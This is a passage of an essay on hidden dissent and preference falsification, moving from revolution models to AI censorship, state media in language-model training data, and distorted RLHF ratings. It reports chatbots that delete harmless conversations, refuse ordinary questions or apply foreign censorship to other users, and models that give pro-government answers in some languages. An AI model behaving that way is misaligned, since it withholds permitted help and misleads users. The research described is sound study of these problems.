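In all, 26 of the 54 societies kept a norm that their members had come to dislike. This proportion can't be generalized to other settings, because the researchers chose the conditions partly to make change difficult. When members set the penalty for leaving the norm, they set it too high and raised it over time, often after losing money in a mismatch, even though they wanted to leave the norm themselves.

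The poll changed nobody's payoffs, yet five of six societies switched from blue to green after it, while none of the baseline societies, which had no poll, did. This helps explain why East Germany's leaders kept their own polls secret. But ignorance of others' opinions was only part of the problem. The instructions told everyone how quickly preferences would shift, so members of the baseline societies could work out that most people wanted green. They stayed with blue because nobody wanted to take the loss from going first.

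Those who went first tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity, and most would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, a 2024 modelling paper, suggests that people who oppose whatever is popular are especially useful for starting change, because a population needs only about half as many of them as of people who ignore social pressure. They lose something by doing so, as Kuran's person with a threshold of 0 does.

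The experiments show that the mechanism can work and that pressure to conform makes the break more abrupt. But the participants were students risking a few dollars, not prison, so the experiments can't establish how much of a real revolution the mechanism explains.

### Chance in large crowds

In Granovetter's model, someone with a threshold of 20% never moves at 19% and always moves at 20%. Macy and Evtushenko point out that real people are less consistent. In their version, a person with threshold T joins with probability

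1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))),

where L is the percentage already taking part. At L = T the probability is 50%. If 1% are rioting, someone who needs 2% has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so one missing person no longer holds up the whole chain.

In simulations without chance, about a quarter of crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25% ended with nearly everyone taking part. The rest failed, and the difference depended on small variations in who was present. With chance included, every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 did so in ten rounds, but the outcomes for groups of ten remained unpredictable.

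Kuran's ten-person example therefore probably exaggerates how much depends on one cautious citizen in a country of millions. In a large population, somebody will act more recklessly than usual. Chance also sometimes produced a few unexpected leaders in crowds where nobody was willing to start, and everyone else followed. Macy and Evtushenko think this may help explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

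People in the simulation can join a protest by mistake and go home unharmed. In a police state, a man who recklessly unfurls a banner may be in a cell by evening, before anyone has followed him, and a censor can keep others from hearing about it. This should make real protests easier to stop early than simulated ones. Even when a crowd's behavior can be predicted from its average threshold for joining, a government that doesn't know the threshold can't make that prediction.

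If chance soon sets off any large crowd that is ready, as their result suggests, then one more brave person probably could not have brought down a hated 40-year regime for most of that time. Before it fell, something must have lowered many people's thresholds at once.

### Soviet troops and divided elites

In East Germany, the obvious possible explanation for why dissent surfaced suddenly in 1989 is a change in how the Soviet army responded. It crushed the revolt of 1953, but in 1989 it stayed in its barracks, as it did in Poland.

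If a change like this lowers everyone's threshold by 10 points, apart from the person already at 0, dissent spreads to all ten people in both Northland and Southland, even without an insult from an official. So the Soviet explanation and Kuran's fit together. Moscow's decision helps explain why the crowds came in 1989 and not in 1979, and hidden dissent helps explain why so many people were ready to join them.

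The Soviet army can't explain everything, though. Its troops had left Romania in 1958, and Ceauşescu still fell within days of his last rally.

In *Uncivil Society*, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that 1989 was mostly an implosion of the communist establishment, and that outside Poland the attention paid to the opposition "falls into the realm of fiction". The New York Review of Books calls this stridently revisionist. Kotkin also describes East Germany as a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. That comparison supports the threshold model, perhaps more than he intended, since a bank run is a cascade in which people withdraw their money because others are withdrawing theirs.

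Kuran finds in Plato the idea that rulers fall only when they quarrel among themselves. He also cites Gordon Tullock's 1987 observation that very inefficient regimes, such as North Korea's and Albania's, tend to survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's Communists lost power in 1992. A quarrel at the top reduces the rewards for loyalty, and in Kuran's model this also reduces how much public opposition people need to see before they join it. But officials hide their opinions at least as carefully as ordinary citizens do, so a split is hardly easier to foresee than a protest. Even Honecker joined his colleagues' unanimous vote to remove him as East Germany's leader.

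A government willing to use force can also suppress open dissent. China's army shot its way into central Beijing in June 1989, and the Communist Party is still in power. Whether soldiers will shoot, and whether people expect them to, seems to matter at least as much as how many people are privately unhappy.

### Opinions that form during the revolt

All of this assumes that people had opinions to hide. In his 2004 book *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman doubts that most Iranians already wanted a revolution and were waiting until it was safe to show it. In his account, people were confused, changed their minds as events unfolded, and came to want a revolution once it began to look possible. If he is right, most of the opinion that brought down the monarchy did not yet exist in 1977, so the CIA and the Shah could not have detected it.

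This is a serious problem for the fifth step, the claim that hidden dissent persists until it surfaces. That claim is also hard to test afterwards, because an Iranian who says in 1980 that she had always hated the Shah may be telling the truth, may have persuaded herself, or may be hiding her past support from the new government.

The evidence from East Germany is better. West German visitors heard more complaints about living conditions from the late 1970s onward, so many East Germans were dissatisfied well before the demonstrations and told their relatives so. But they did not necessarily want to abolish the country. In October 1989 the crowds in Leipzig chanted "We are the people" and mostly demanded reform. Calls for reunification became common only after the Wall opened.

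Kuran and Kurzman are probably each right about part of what happened. People hid grievances they had held for years, and they worked out what to do about them while marching. A perfect secret poll in August 1989 would have revealed the grievances, but not a majority for reunification, which people had yet to consider seriously.

### Can anything refute a theory of surprise?

Kuran's theory says that some revolutions will surprise everyone, so a surprising revolution counts as a success for the theory. If a hated regime stays in power, the explanation is that its citizens' thresholds for joining a revolt were too high, which nobody could have known. Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…*, a blog post about the Arab Spring, concludes from the threshold model that a repressive regime whose people have grievances could always tumble, a claim compatible with almost any outcome.

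Kuran's choice of cases is a further problem. He compares himself to a medical researcher who studies why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks, and he leaves out changes of regime that people saw coming. That is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but not to estimate how often hidden dissent leads to an eruption. Such an estimate would require listing all the regimes with a lot of hidden dissent in a given year and counting how many fell. List experiments in China found plenty of hidden dissent, and Xi Jinping is still in office, but a single case can't confirm or refute a general claim.

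However, evidence could disprove parts of the theory. If honest private records from before a revolution showed that most people sincerely supported the government, hidden dissent could not explain its fall. If the strongest opponents were the last to protest openly and mild critics the first, thresholds would not depend on private preferences in the way Kuran says. Duffy and Lafky note that he suggested looking for such evidence in history, as Darwin did, while warning that natural experiments are rarely precise enough.

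In the laboratory experiments that varied the tipping point, Andreoni and colleagues correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 23 of 24 societies. They could predict this precisely because they had set the payoffs themselves. The mechanism therefore leads to testable predictions, and most have held up. The claim that it caused any particular revolution remains close to untestable.

### Bangladesh, Syria and Iran

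In East Germany, events took people by surprise, huge crowds protested, and the regime collapsed, all at the same time. Recent cases show that each can happen without the others.

| Case | Surprise | Mass protest | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Yes, mainly the speed | Yes | Yes |
| Syria, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iran, January 2026 | Less, after earlier waves of protest | Yes | No |

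Bangladesh looks most like Kuran's model. In January 2024, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina won a fourth consecutive term in an election that the main opposition party boycotted. That summer, students protested against a quota system for government jobs. Security forces killed hundreds of people, but the protests grew, and the protesters began demanding her resignation. On 5 August she fled to India. The quota dispute was the kind of minor event Kuran has in mind, but the killings were a major one, and they seem to have lowered more thresholds than they raised. The army's refusal to enforce a curfew against the crowds also mattered. Hasina's opponents had never been very well hidden, but few people knew how many others would join them.

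Syria fits the theory of mass protest badly. Rebels began an offensive in late November 2024, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December, by which time Bashar al-Assad had fled to Russia. No mass protest forced him out. Syrians had shown their opposition openly in 2011, and a civil war had followed, so it was already clear that many people hated him. The surprise was that his army barely fought. Soldiers who had obeyed for years deserted when they saw others doing so and no longer expected help from Russia or Iran. If there was a cascade of hidden dissent, it ran through the regime's own ranks, among the people whose loyalty a ruler most needs to know and who have the strongest reasons to feign it.

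The Iranian regime used lethal force against mass protests in January 2026 and survived. Iranians had protested in large numbers in 2009, 2019 and 2022, so their discontent was already known. The threshold model can accommodate this outcome, although Kuran's example shows only how protest grows. Suppose dissent has reached 90% in Northland and a crackdown raises everyone's threshold by 10 points. The nine people in the streets still have enough company to stay. If the crackdown raises thresholds by 20 points, the most cautious of the nine goes home, which leaves too few for the next most cautious, and so on until nobody is left.

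Making a half-hearted crackdown slightly harsher can therefore turn complete failure into complete success, but a government can't know in advance whether the crackdown it orders is harsh enough. The ten Northlanders think the same of their government as they did at the beginning, but open dissent, which was 10% before the insult, is now zero.

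## AI systems trained on what watched people write

A ruler who could see which citizens were ready to protest, and how many others would follow them, would have little to fear from hidden dissent. Polls and informers have never reliably given rulers this information. Artificial intelligence might seem able to provide it, since software can go through every post and payment in a country, which no secret police force could do.

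The historian Yuval Harari made a well-known version of this argument in 2018. He expected authoritarian governments to collect huge amounts of data on what people say and do, and use machine learning to work out what people want and manipulate it. (Machine-learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following a programmer's rules.) Trying to concentrate all information in one place had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but Harari thought it might become "their decisive advantage".

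Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) sums up their case. They argue that officials doctor any figure that affects their careers, and that machine learning cannot fix this because the problem is political. Software can also make its own errors worse. If it sends more police to one district, they record more crime there, and the software then sends even more. Critics can point this out in a democracy, but few people can do so safely in a dictatorship.

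Farrell admits these were plausible claims rather than findings. They also concern dishonest officials more than frightened citizens. He cites an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang as evidence about citizens.

### A censor with too few examples

To automate censorship, a company trains software on posts labelled as sensitive or harmless, and the software learns which words and phrases tend to go with each label. It needs plenty of examples of both. Suppose that in a fairly free country, 50,000 out of every million posts attack the government. After years of arrests and deletions, there might be only 500, many of them in coded language. Software trained on those posts would have a hundredth as many attacks to learn from, and hardly any plainly worded ones.

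*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) gave its name to the loss of useful training data when repression changes what people write.

Yang started with about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, Yang scored their political sensitivity with a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had built for that purpose. This let him approximate the tools that Chinese censors use. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of the study, reports that AI gets worse at censorship as repression increases, and that its accuracy falls most during political crises.

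Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped. In the invented example, a second million posts would add another 500 similarly cautious attacks, and the sentences people were afraid to write would still be missing. Adding Chinese-language posts about similar subjects from Twitter did help. China's censors do not control Twitter, so the software could learn from the kind of language that people on Weibo avoid.

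Any censorship software would probably struggle in a crisis, when people write about things nobody had mentioned before. But earlier repression reduces its accuracy more in a crisis than in quiet times, which is the more important result. An abstract of the 2023 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), attributes this to people revealing their true preferences in a crisis. If Kurzman is right about Iran, some of those preferences are new. The software would miss them either way, because it can't learn from opinions that people hid or had not yet formed.

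The experiment is about deleting posts, which is different from knowing what people think. If the software misses thousands of angry posts, the government can still read them. The greater risk to the government is that citizens will read them too, learn that others share their anger, and may become more willing to act on it.

### How censors make up for missing data

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026) doubts that posts from abroad can solve the problem. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, has reason to hope that the censors will fail. He points out that Weibo users write in puns and homophones that rarely appear on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to write sensitive posts would not know them. He also cites simulations in which extra data did not make up for the bias in the original data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since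 the Twitter posts could improve the software a lot without making it as accurate as it would have been in a freer country.

Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that the state cannot collect their coded language and train its software on it. This advice could backfire, because openly critical posts from Twitter improved the software in Yang's experiment.

Censors can also catch up quickly once they notice a new subject. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Software trained that August would have had no basis for treating "150 years old" as sensitive. Discussion rose sharply on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on the messaging app WeChat. The message vanished from his phone,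 and his colleague never received it.

Law explains that software does the first scan, but human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases. The reviewers can supply the labels that the software lacks, so its blind spot should last only through the early part of a crisis. Censors can also work around missing text by judging the writer instead of the post. Law describes a report by the research group InterSecLab, based on leaked material, about the surveillance and censorship technology that China exports. The technology uses AI to score behaviour and flag some users as suspicious, and human analysts then review the alerts.

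### Ten threats in a million people

A government may want to find dangerous people rather than dangerous posts. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that simple arithmetic makes this difficult. Software for this purpose gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. The paper's term for this level is "decision threshold", but "cut-off" avoids confusion with the thresholds at which people join a protest.

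Suppose that ten people in a population of a million are real threats and that the software is right 99% of the time about threats and innocents alike. It will almost certainly catch nine or all ten of the threats. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000 innocents. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in a thousand. The government can move the cut-off, but it then has to accept more of one kind of error to get less of the other. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two rows use invented numbers.

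| Cut-off | Real threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | People flagged for each threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 100,000 | 10,001 |
| Middle | 9.9 on average | 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| High | 5 | 100 | 21 |

A low cut-off for flagging people as threats leads the police to harass 100,000 people who had done nothing, some of whom may turn against the government as a result, while a high one lets half of the real threats escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and say that better AI cannot remove it.

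The arithmetic doesn't support so strong a claim. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag about ten innocents along with the ten threats, and most police states could tolerate that. Anastasopoulos and Lian have better reasons to doubt that software will become so accurate. People change their habits once they know what the software looks for, so last year's data become less useful for predicting this year's behaviour. Local officials suppress or inflate alerts depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Companies that sell the software have a reason to exaggerate how well it works.

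The police may still be able to handle 10,000 false alarms, since they have narrowed a million suspects down to 10,000. If checking one alert takes an hour and an officer works 2,000 hours a year, five officers could check them all in a year. At the same rate, China's 1.4 billion people would produce about 14 million alerts, which would take 7,000 officers a year to check. A large state could employ that many, though the checking would be slow, and a dangerous person might act before anyone reached his file. The dilemma is much harsher if the government punishes people as soon as the software flags them.

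The arithmetic also applies only to rare targets, and widespread discontent is not rare. If 300,000 people in the same million secretly disapproved of the government, software that was right 99% of the time would correctly flag 297,000 of them and wrongly flag 7,000 others. That would put disapproval at 30.4%, close to the true 30%. Reaching 99% would be difficult, because training the software would require a large set of people whose private opinions were known, and people who hide their opinions do not volunteer to reveal them.

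### Health codes and blank sheets of paper

China's health codes show what can happen when a cut-off triggers a penalty automatically. During the pandemic, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a March 2020 report that location errors by the phone company China Mobile had caused some of the mistaken red codes.

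In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. When they planned to travel to a protest, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health data would have seen a rise in disease risk, and not the anger about the banks that was behind it.

That October, someone hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The sheets contained no forbidden words for software to find, but people understood what they meant. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the wider movement against lockdowns had grown over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance.

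On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Official messages switched from a "people's war" against the virus to reassurance. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening followed by abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

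The episode fits their argument in part. Rigid rules enforced by software did create grievances, and the surveillance did not prevent the protests. But the health codes were designed to control a disease, not to predict dissent, and most of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves. People would probably have resented being locked in their homes even if officials had used paper lists. The economy was also under strain, so the protests may not have been the main reason for the change of policy. There is no sign that false approval had misled Xi. He may have known that people were tired of lockdowns and thought the policy was worth their anger.

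Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest another way AI could make a ruler's information worse. A government that advertises its software as all-seeing can frighten people into silence far beyond its real ability to watch them. This saves effort but makes the remaining speech less informative. A ruler could reach the fourth step of the five-step argument this way without believing his approval ratings, as long as he values obedience more than information. It is uncertain how well this works, since Karpa's reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan had only a small effect.

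### Faces, phones and payments

A state can record much that does not depend on what people are willing to say. A camera records a person's face whether or not the person is afraid, a phone reveals its location, and a payment shows what someone bought. Chinese companies are among the best in the world at building face-recognition software, which suggests that the authoritarian data problem does not affect all data equally.

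Economists led by David Yang of Harvard (no connection with Eddie Yang's experiment) investigated why. According to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, they identified about 1,000 Chinese companies with contracts to supply face-recognition software to local police, which presumably gave the companies access to surveillance video. The researchers compared contracts in police districts with more cameras than average to contracts in districts with fewer. Companies that won contracts in the districts with more cameras soon released more software for governments and for commercial customers such as shops.

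The researchers counted products, so the result does not directly show that the software recognised faces more accurately. Still, more surveillance seems to have helped these companies, whereas in Eddie Yang's experiment more repression made the software worse. The difference is in the data, since people can stop writing critical posts but most of them can't hide their faces from cameras.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more and were more likely to export their products. If this is right, AI already helps the Chinese government stay in power, even if it fails to learn some of what the public thinks.

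Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the police already have a suspect, but say it is much less reliable at picking out risky people from millions of ordinary citizens. People can also fool cameras, as protesters in Hong Kong did with masks, umbrellas and laser pointers, or fool phone tracking by leaving their phones at home.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret. If everyone at Ceauşescu's last rally had carried a smartphone, location data would have made 100,000 people look like his supporters. Some behaviour is more revealing because it is expensive to fake. A family that moves its savings abroad is probably worried, even if it tells a pollster that everything is fine, but payment data would not show whether it feared the government, a recession or a divorce.

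Data like these mostly help a ruler find people and stop them. He may still not know how many others agree with them. A very repressive ruler in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues is in a similar position. He learns almost nothing from applause but keeps power because he can use force so easily. AI could make it easier for rulers to reach that position.

### State media in the training data of chatbots

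A chatbot is based on a large language model, which learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it from the internet. If most of the text in a language describes a government favourably, the model's predictions in that language will tend to be favourable too. Developers later adjust the model using human ratings, which raise a similar problem.

Repression can change the text that AI systems learn from in three ways. Censors delete some of it, frightened people never write some of it, and the state adds its own. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a developer who wants Chinese text has to take most of it from an internet that the Communist Party controls. Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has about 1.3 million entries, while Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese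 alternative, has more than 27 million. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviews Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan, who describes text in simplified Chinese as in some ways "already pre-censored".

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured the state's contribution to AI training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for long overlaps in wording between these articles and CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training.

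About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched the state's text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites, where people and companies had copied the wording, so a developer could not remove the state's text just by blocking official websites.

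Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. To test whether it included the same text, the researchers gave the companies' models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese internet. This suggests that the state media phrases were in the training data.

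To test whether training text affects a model's answers, the researchers also trained separate copies of Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other news from state-controlled media had a weaker effect, and a random sample of Chinese web text had the weakest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

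The effect was strongest in Chinese, so the researchers looked for it in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. With GPT-3.5, the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

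When an AI model judged instead, the figures ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company gave more pro-Beijing answers in Chinese than the smaller one did. The pattern also held for questions from real users about Xi or the Communist Party.

The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones.

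### What matching text cannot detect

These tests are strong evidence that state media affect language models, though no single test is conclusive. The researchers acknowledge that they can't know how closely their Llama experiment resembles how companies train commercial models. The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. People in countries with less press freedom also tell pollsters that they have more confidence in their governments, and some of them mean it, so some of the favourable text may be sincere.

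The tests reveal much less about people who hide their views, because matching can find text that the state added but not text that people were too afraid to write. Suppose people in a country would freely write 60 critical posts and 40 supportive ones. Fear stops 50 of the critical posts, so 80% of the remaining posts support the government. If the state then adds 40 posts of its own, the figure rises to 89%. A researcher who found and removed all 40 would get back to 80%, when the true figure is 40%. In this example, silence accounts for 40 of the 49 percentage points of error.

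The monitor here is the developer, who may be in California and mean no harm. Its model can pass a distorted record on to users who never see where an answer came from, which Waight and colleagues compare to laundering. A company could hide the differences between its model's answers in different languages by having the model translate every question into English first, but the researchers point out that the influence would remain.

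Political restrictions from authoritarian countries can also affect people in freer ones. In tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, American models sometimes behaved as though these restrictions applied to users elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy".

Censored models can also mislead an authoritarian government if its own officials use them. China requires models on its domestic market to restrict sensitive content. Pan told Truex that she once asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation when Mao Zedong came up. Margaret Roberts, who worked on the experiment with Llama, found that DeepSeek refused some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. An official who asked such a model to summarise a year of petitions might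 get a summary that left out the most important complaints. However, a government can order an uncensored version for its own use, and Pan and Roberts both say that the censored models perform very well on most other tasks.

### Survey respondents who do not exist

Researchers can also use language models as a cheap substitute for opinion polls. They describe a person to the model, for example a 45-year-old woman in Chengdu with a degree, and ask it to answer a survey as she would. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated poll, a method called silicon sampling.

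In June 2024, the Chinese company Tencent described a way to create a billion simulated people from web data. Ho points out in *Authoritarian Reality Simulation Using Large Language Models* that governments could test policies on simulated people before introducing them. A ruler might prefer this to a real poll because it doesn't require asking the public anything. Simulated people have no reason to fear the police, but the model that generates their answers learned from real people who did, so it may repeat what those people said in public.

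There is some evidence on how well such polls work.

- *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) compared simulated answers with real ones in several countries. The simulations did better for the United States than for China, where their accuracy on political opinions was close to random guessing.
- *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used the European Social Survey. As its title says, the simulated answers reflected assumptions about whole countries rather than differences between individuals.
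- *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) looks for ways to make simulated respondents less inclined to give answers that sound good. It relies mainly on an American election survey with 5,441 respondents, so it deals with social approval rather than fear of the state.

The result for China does not necessarily mean that simulations overstate support for the government, since a model that guessed at random between "yes" and "no" would put approval at 50%, far below what Chinese polls report. If the European result also held in China, and simulations gave everyone roughly the national answer, they would miss differences between ethnic groups. List experiments in China suggested that ethnic minorities hide more dissent than the Han majority does.

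All three studies treat what people told pollsters as the correct answer. Ho's plan does the same, comparing simulated people from 90 countries with the World Values Survey. This is a sensible way to check whether a simulation can replace an ordinary poll, but not whether it repeats the poll's mistakes. A simulation that matched what people in China openly said about Xi in 2020 would get a perfect score, although list experiments put his support more than 20 points lower.

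A direct test would compare simulated answers with results from both ordinary questions and list experiments, in several countries where the two results differ widely and several where they are close. If the simulations followed the answers to ordinary questions everywhere, they would be reproducing expressed opinion. The list experiments would be an imperfect benchmark, because longer lists can lower the count for reasons other than fear. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* notes that ordinary questions may even be more accurate in some settings.

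Running a list experiment on the simulated people would not solve the problem. A frightened woman in Chengdu has an opinion that she might reveal if a list hid her answer, but the simulated version of her is based only on what the model learned from text. If she and everyone like her kept that opinion out of the text, a list experiment will not recover it.

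## AI systems trained on feedback from people who are watched

A language model trained only on text, with whatever gaps censors and frightened writers left in it, can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers and then train it on people's ratings of its own answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of these raters work for a company that checks their choices, and others are customers whose conversations the developer stores. This makes the developer the monitor, and if the raters hide what they think, it builds their false ratings into a product.

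### How ratings train a model

A rater reads a question and two answers and picks the answer she prefers. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. Training adjusts the scores until they predict which answer a rater will pick. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers score well, using the reward model in place of the raters.

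The scores and the choices are usually linked by a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Only the difference between them matters. Equal scores mean that raters choose A half the time. If A scores 1 unit more than B, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 units more, 95%. The formula also works in reverse. If raters choose A with frequency p, the gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)).

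### What a penalty does to the scores

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to the question of whether a new pension law will help retired people. Answer A says that most of them will lose money, and answer B says that they will all gain. The rater privately favours A by 1 unit, so she would choose it 73% of the time if nobody were looking. But her employer also works for the government, and she thinks that choosing A could get her into trouble. If that risk lowers her preference for A by 2 units, it becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and she chooses A only 27% of the time.

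A reward model trained on choices like hers will score B one unit above A. It would do the same if the raters preferred B by one unit and feared no penalty. The ratings contain only the sum of the preference and the penalty, so the reward model can't separate them.

Collecting more ratings only makes the developer much surer of the wrong gap, −1, because the margin of error falls from about 0.44 with 100 ratings to about 0.04 with 10,000.

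If only some of the raters face the penalty, the error is smaller but does not average out.

| Raters who face the penalty | How often raters choose A | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | +1.0 |
| 20% | 64% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All | 27% | −1.0 |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines the same problem in raters under stress, who might come to prefer comforting answers. Random mistakes cancel out in a large set of ratings, but a shift that many raters share carries over into the reward model. The paper presents this effect as a hypothesis, and its size in real systems is unknown.

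The last stage of training can enlarge the error. Developers penalise the language model for straying from its starting version. In an idealised form of this process, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is A's reward score minus B's and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives A and B equally often at first and λ is 0.1. If pressure moves the raters from choosing A 50% of the time to 53%, the gap rises from 0 to 0.12, and the trained model gives A rather than B 77% of the time.

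Raters also tend to work in large groups for the same few contractors, so their ratings are less independent than they look. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, give no more precision than 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among real raters. The correlation would not change the size of the bias, but a developer who ignored it would be far too confident in the result.

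The developer may not notice the false ratings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that corrupted the ratings used to train several reward models. The reward signal halved only after between a sixth and a third of the ratings were corrupted, so reward models can still work with quite a few false answers. But the standard measure of accuracy hardly changed even at that level of corruption. Fear would also distort ratings on only a few topics. If 2% of comparisons are about the government and fear reverses half of those, only 1% of all the ratings are wrong, and an overall check is very unlikely to reveal it.

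### Raters whose employers check their answers

Companies that buy ratings have reason to check them. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, researchers paid online workers to label posts by their stance on Brexit and found that several of the busiest workers weren't reading the posts. The researchers then compared each worker's labels with the majority label from the seven others who had labelled the same post. They discarded the work of anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time, and later hired only people who had matched it at least half the time.

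This makes sense for labels that most careful readers would agree on, but it is riskier for preferences. A rater who honestly disagrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons matches it on only 40%, and under the second rule she would lose the work. Her opinion would then be missing from the record even if nobody was afraid to give one, because the employer would have removed it, much as a censor would, while thinking it was removing careless work.

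If raters know about the rule, they also have a reason to guess what their colleagues will choose. Their position then resembles that in Kuran's model, where the reward for expressing an opinion grows with the number of people who already express it.

AI developers have used similar checks. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when OpenAI trained GPT-3, it selected raters who often agreed with one another, and they agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic selected people who wrote well, and they agreed 63% of the time. OpenAI's higher rate could be due to clearer questions, more like-minded raters or more guessing. Some developers also compare raters' choices with "gold label" answers that the designers wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) raises the question of whether developers should remove raters who give too many unexpected answers,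 and notes that technical reports often don't explain such decisions.

On matters of taste, test questions have the same weakness as majority votes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference ratings have no known correct answers to check against. A rater who fails a test question about politics may simply disagree with the person who wrote it.

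There is some evidence that raters respond to this pressure. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data for AI. It describes workers in poorer countries who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they might not get paid otherwise. Some projects have monitored workers' faces or brainwaves. But a review of this kind can't establish how many ratings the pressure changed.

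No published experiment seems to have measured the size of this penalty, though it would not be hard to do. A developer could randomly assign raters to two groups, tell one that their pay depends on agreeing with colleagues, pay the other a flat rate, and give both the same comparisons. If the flat-rate group chose A 73% of the time and the other group chose it 27% of the time, their score gaps would differ by 2 units, which would be the size of the penalty. Real differences would probably be much smaller, since the reminder of surveillance in Karpa's experiment moved most answers by only a few points.

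### Users whose conversations the company keeps

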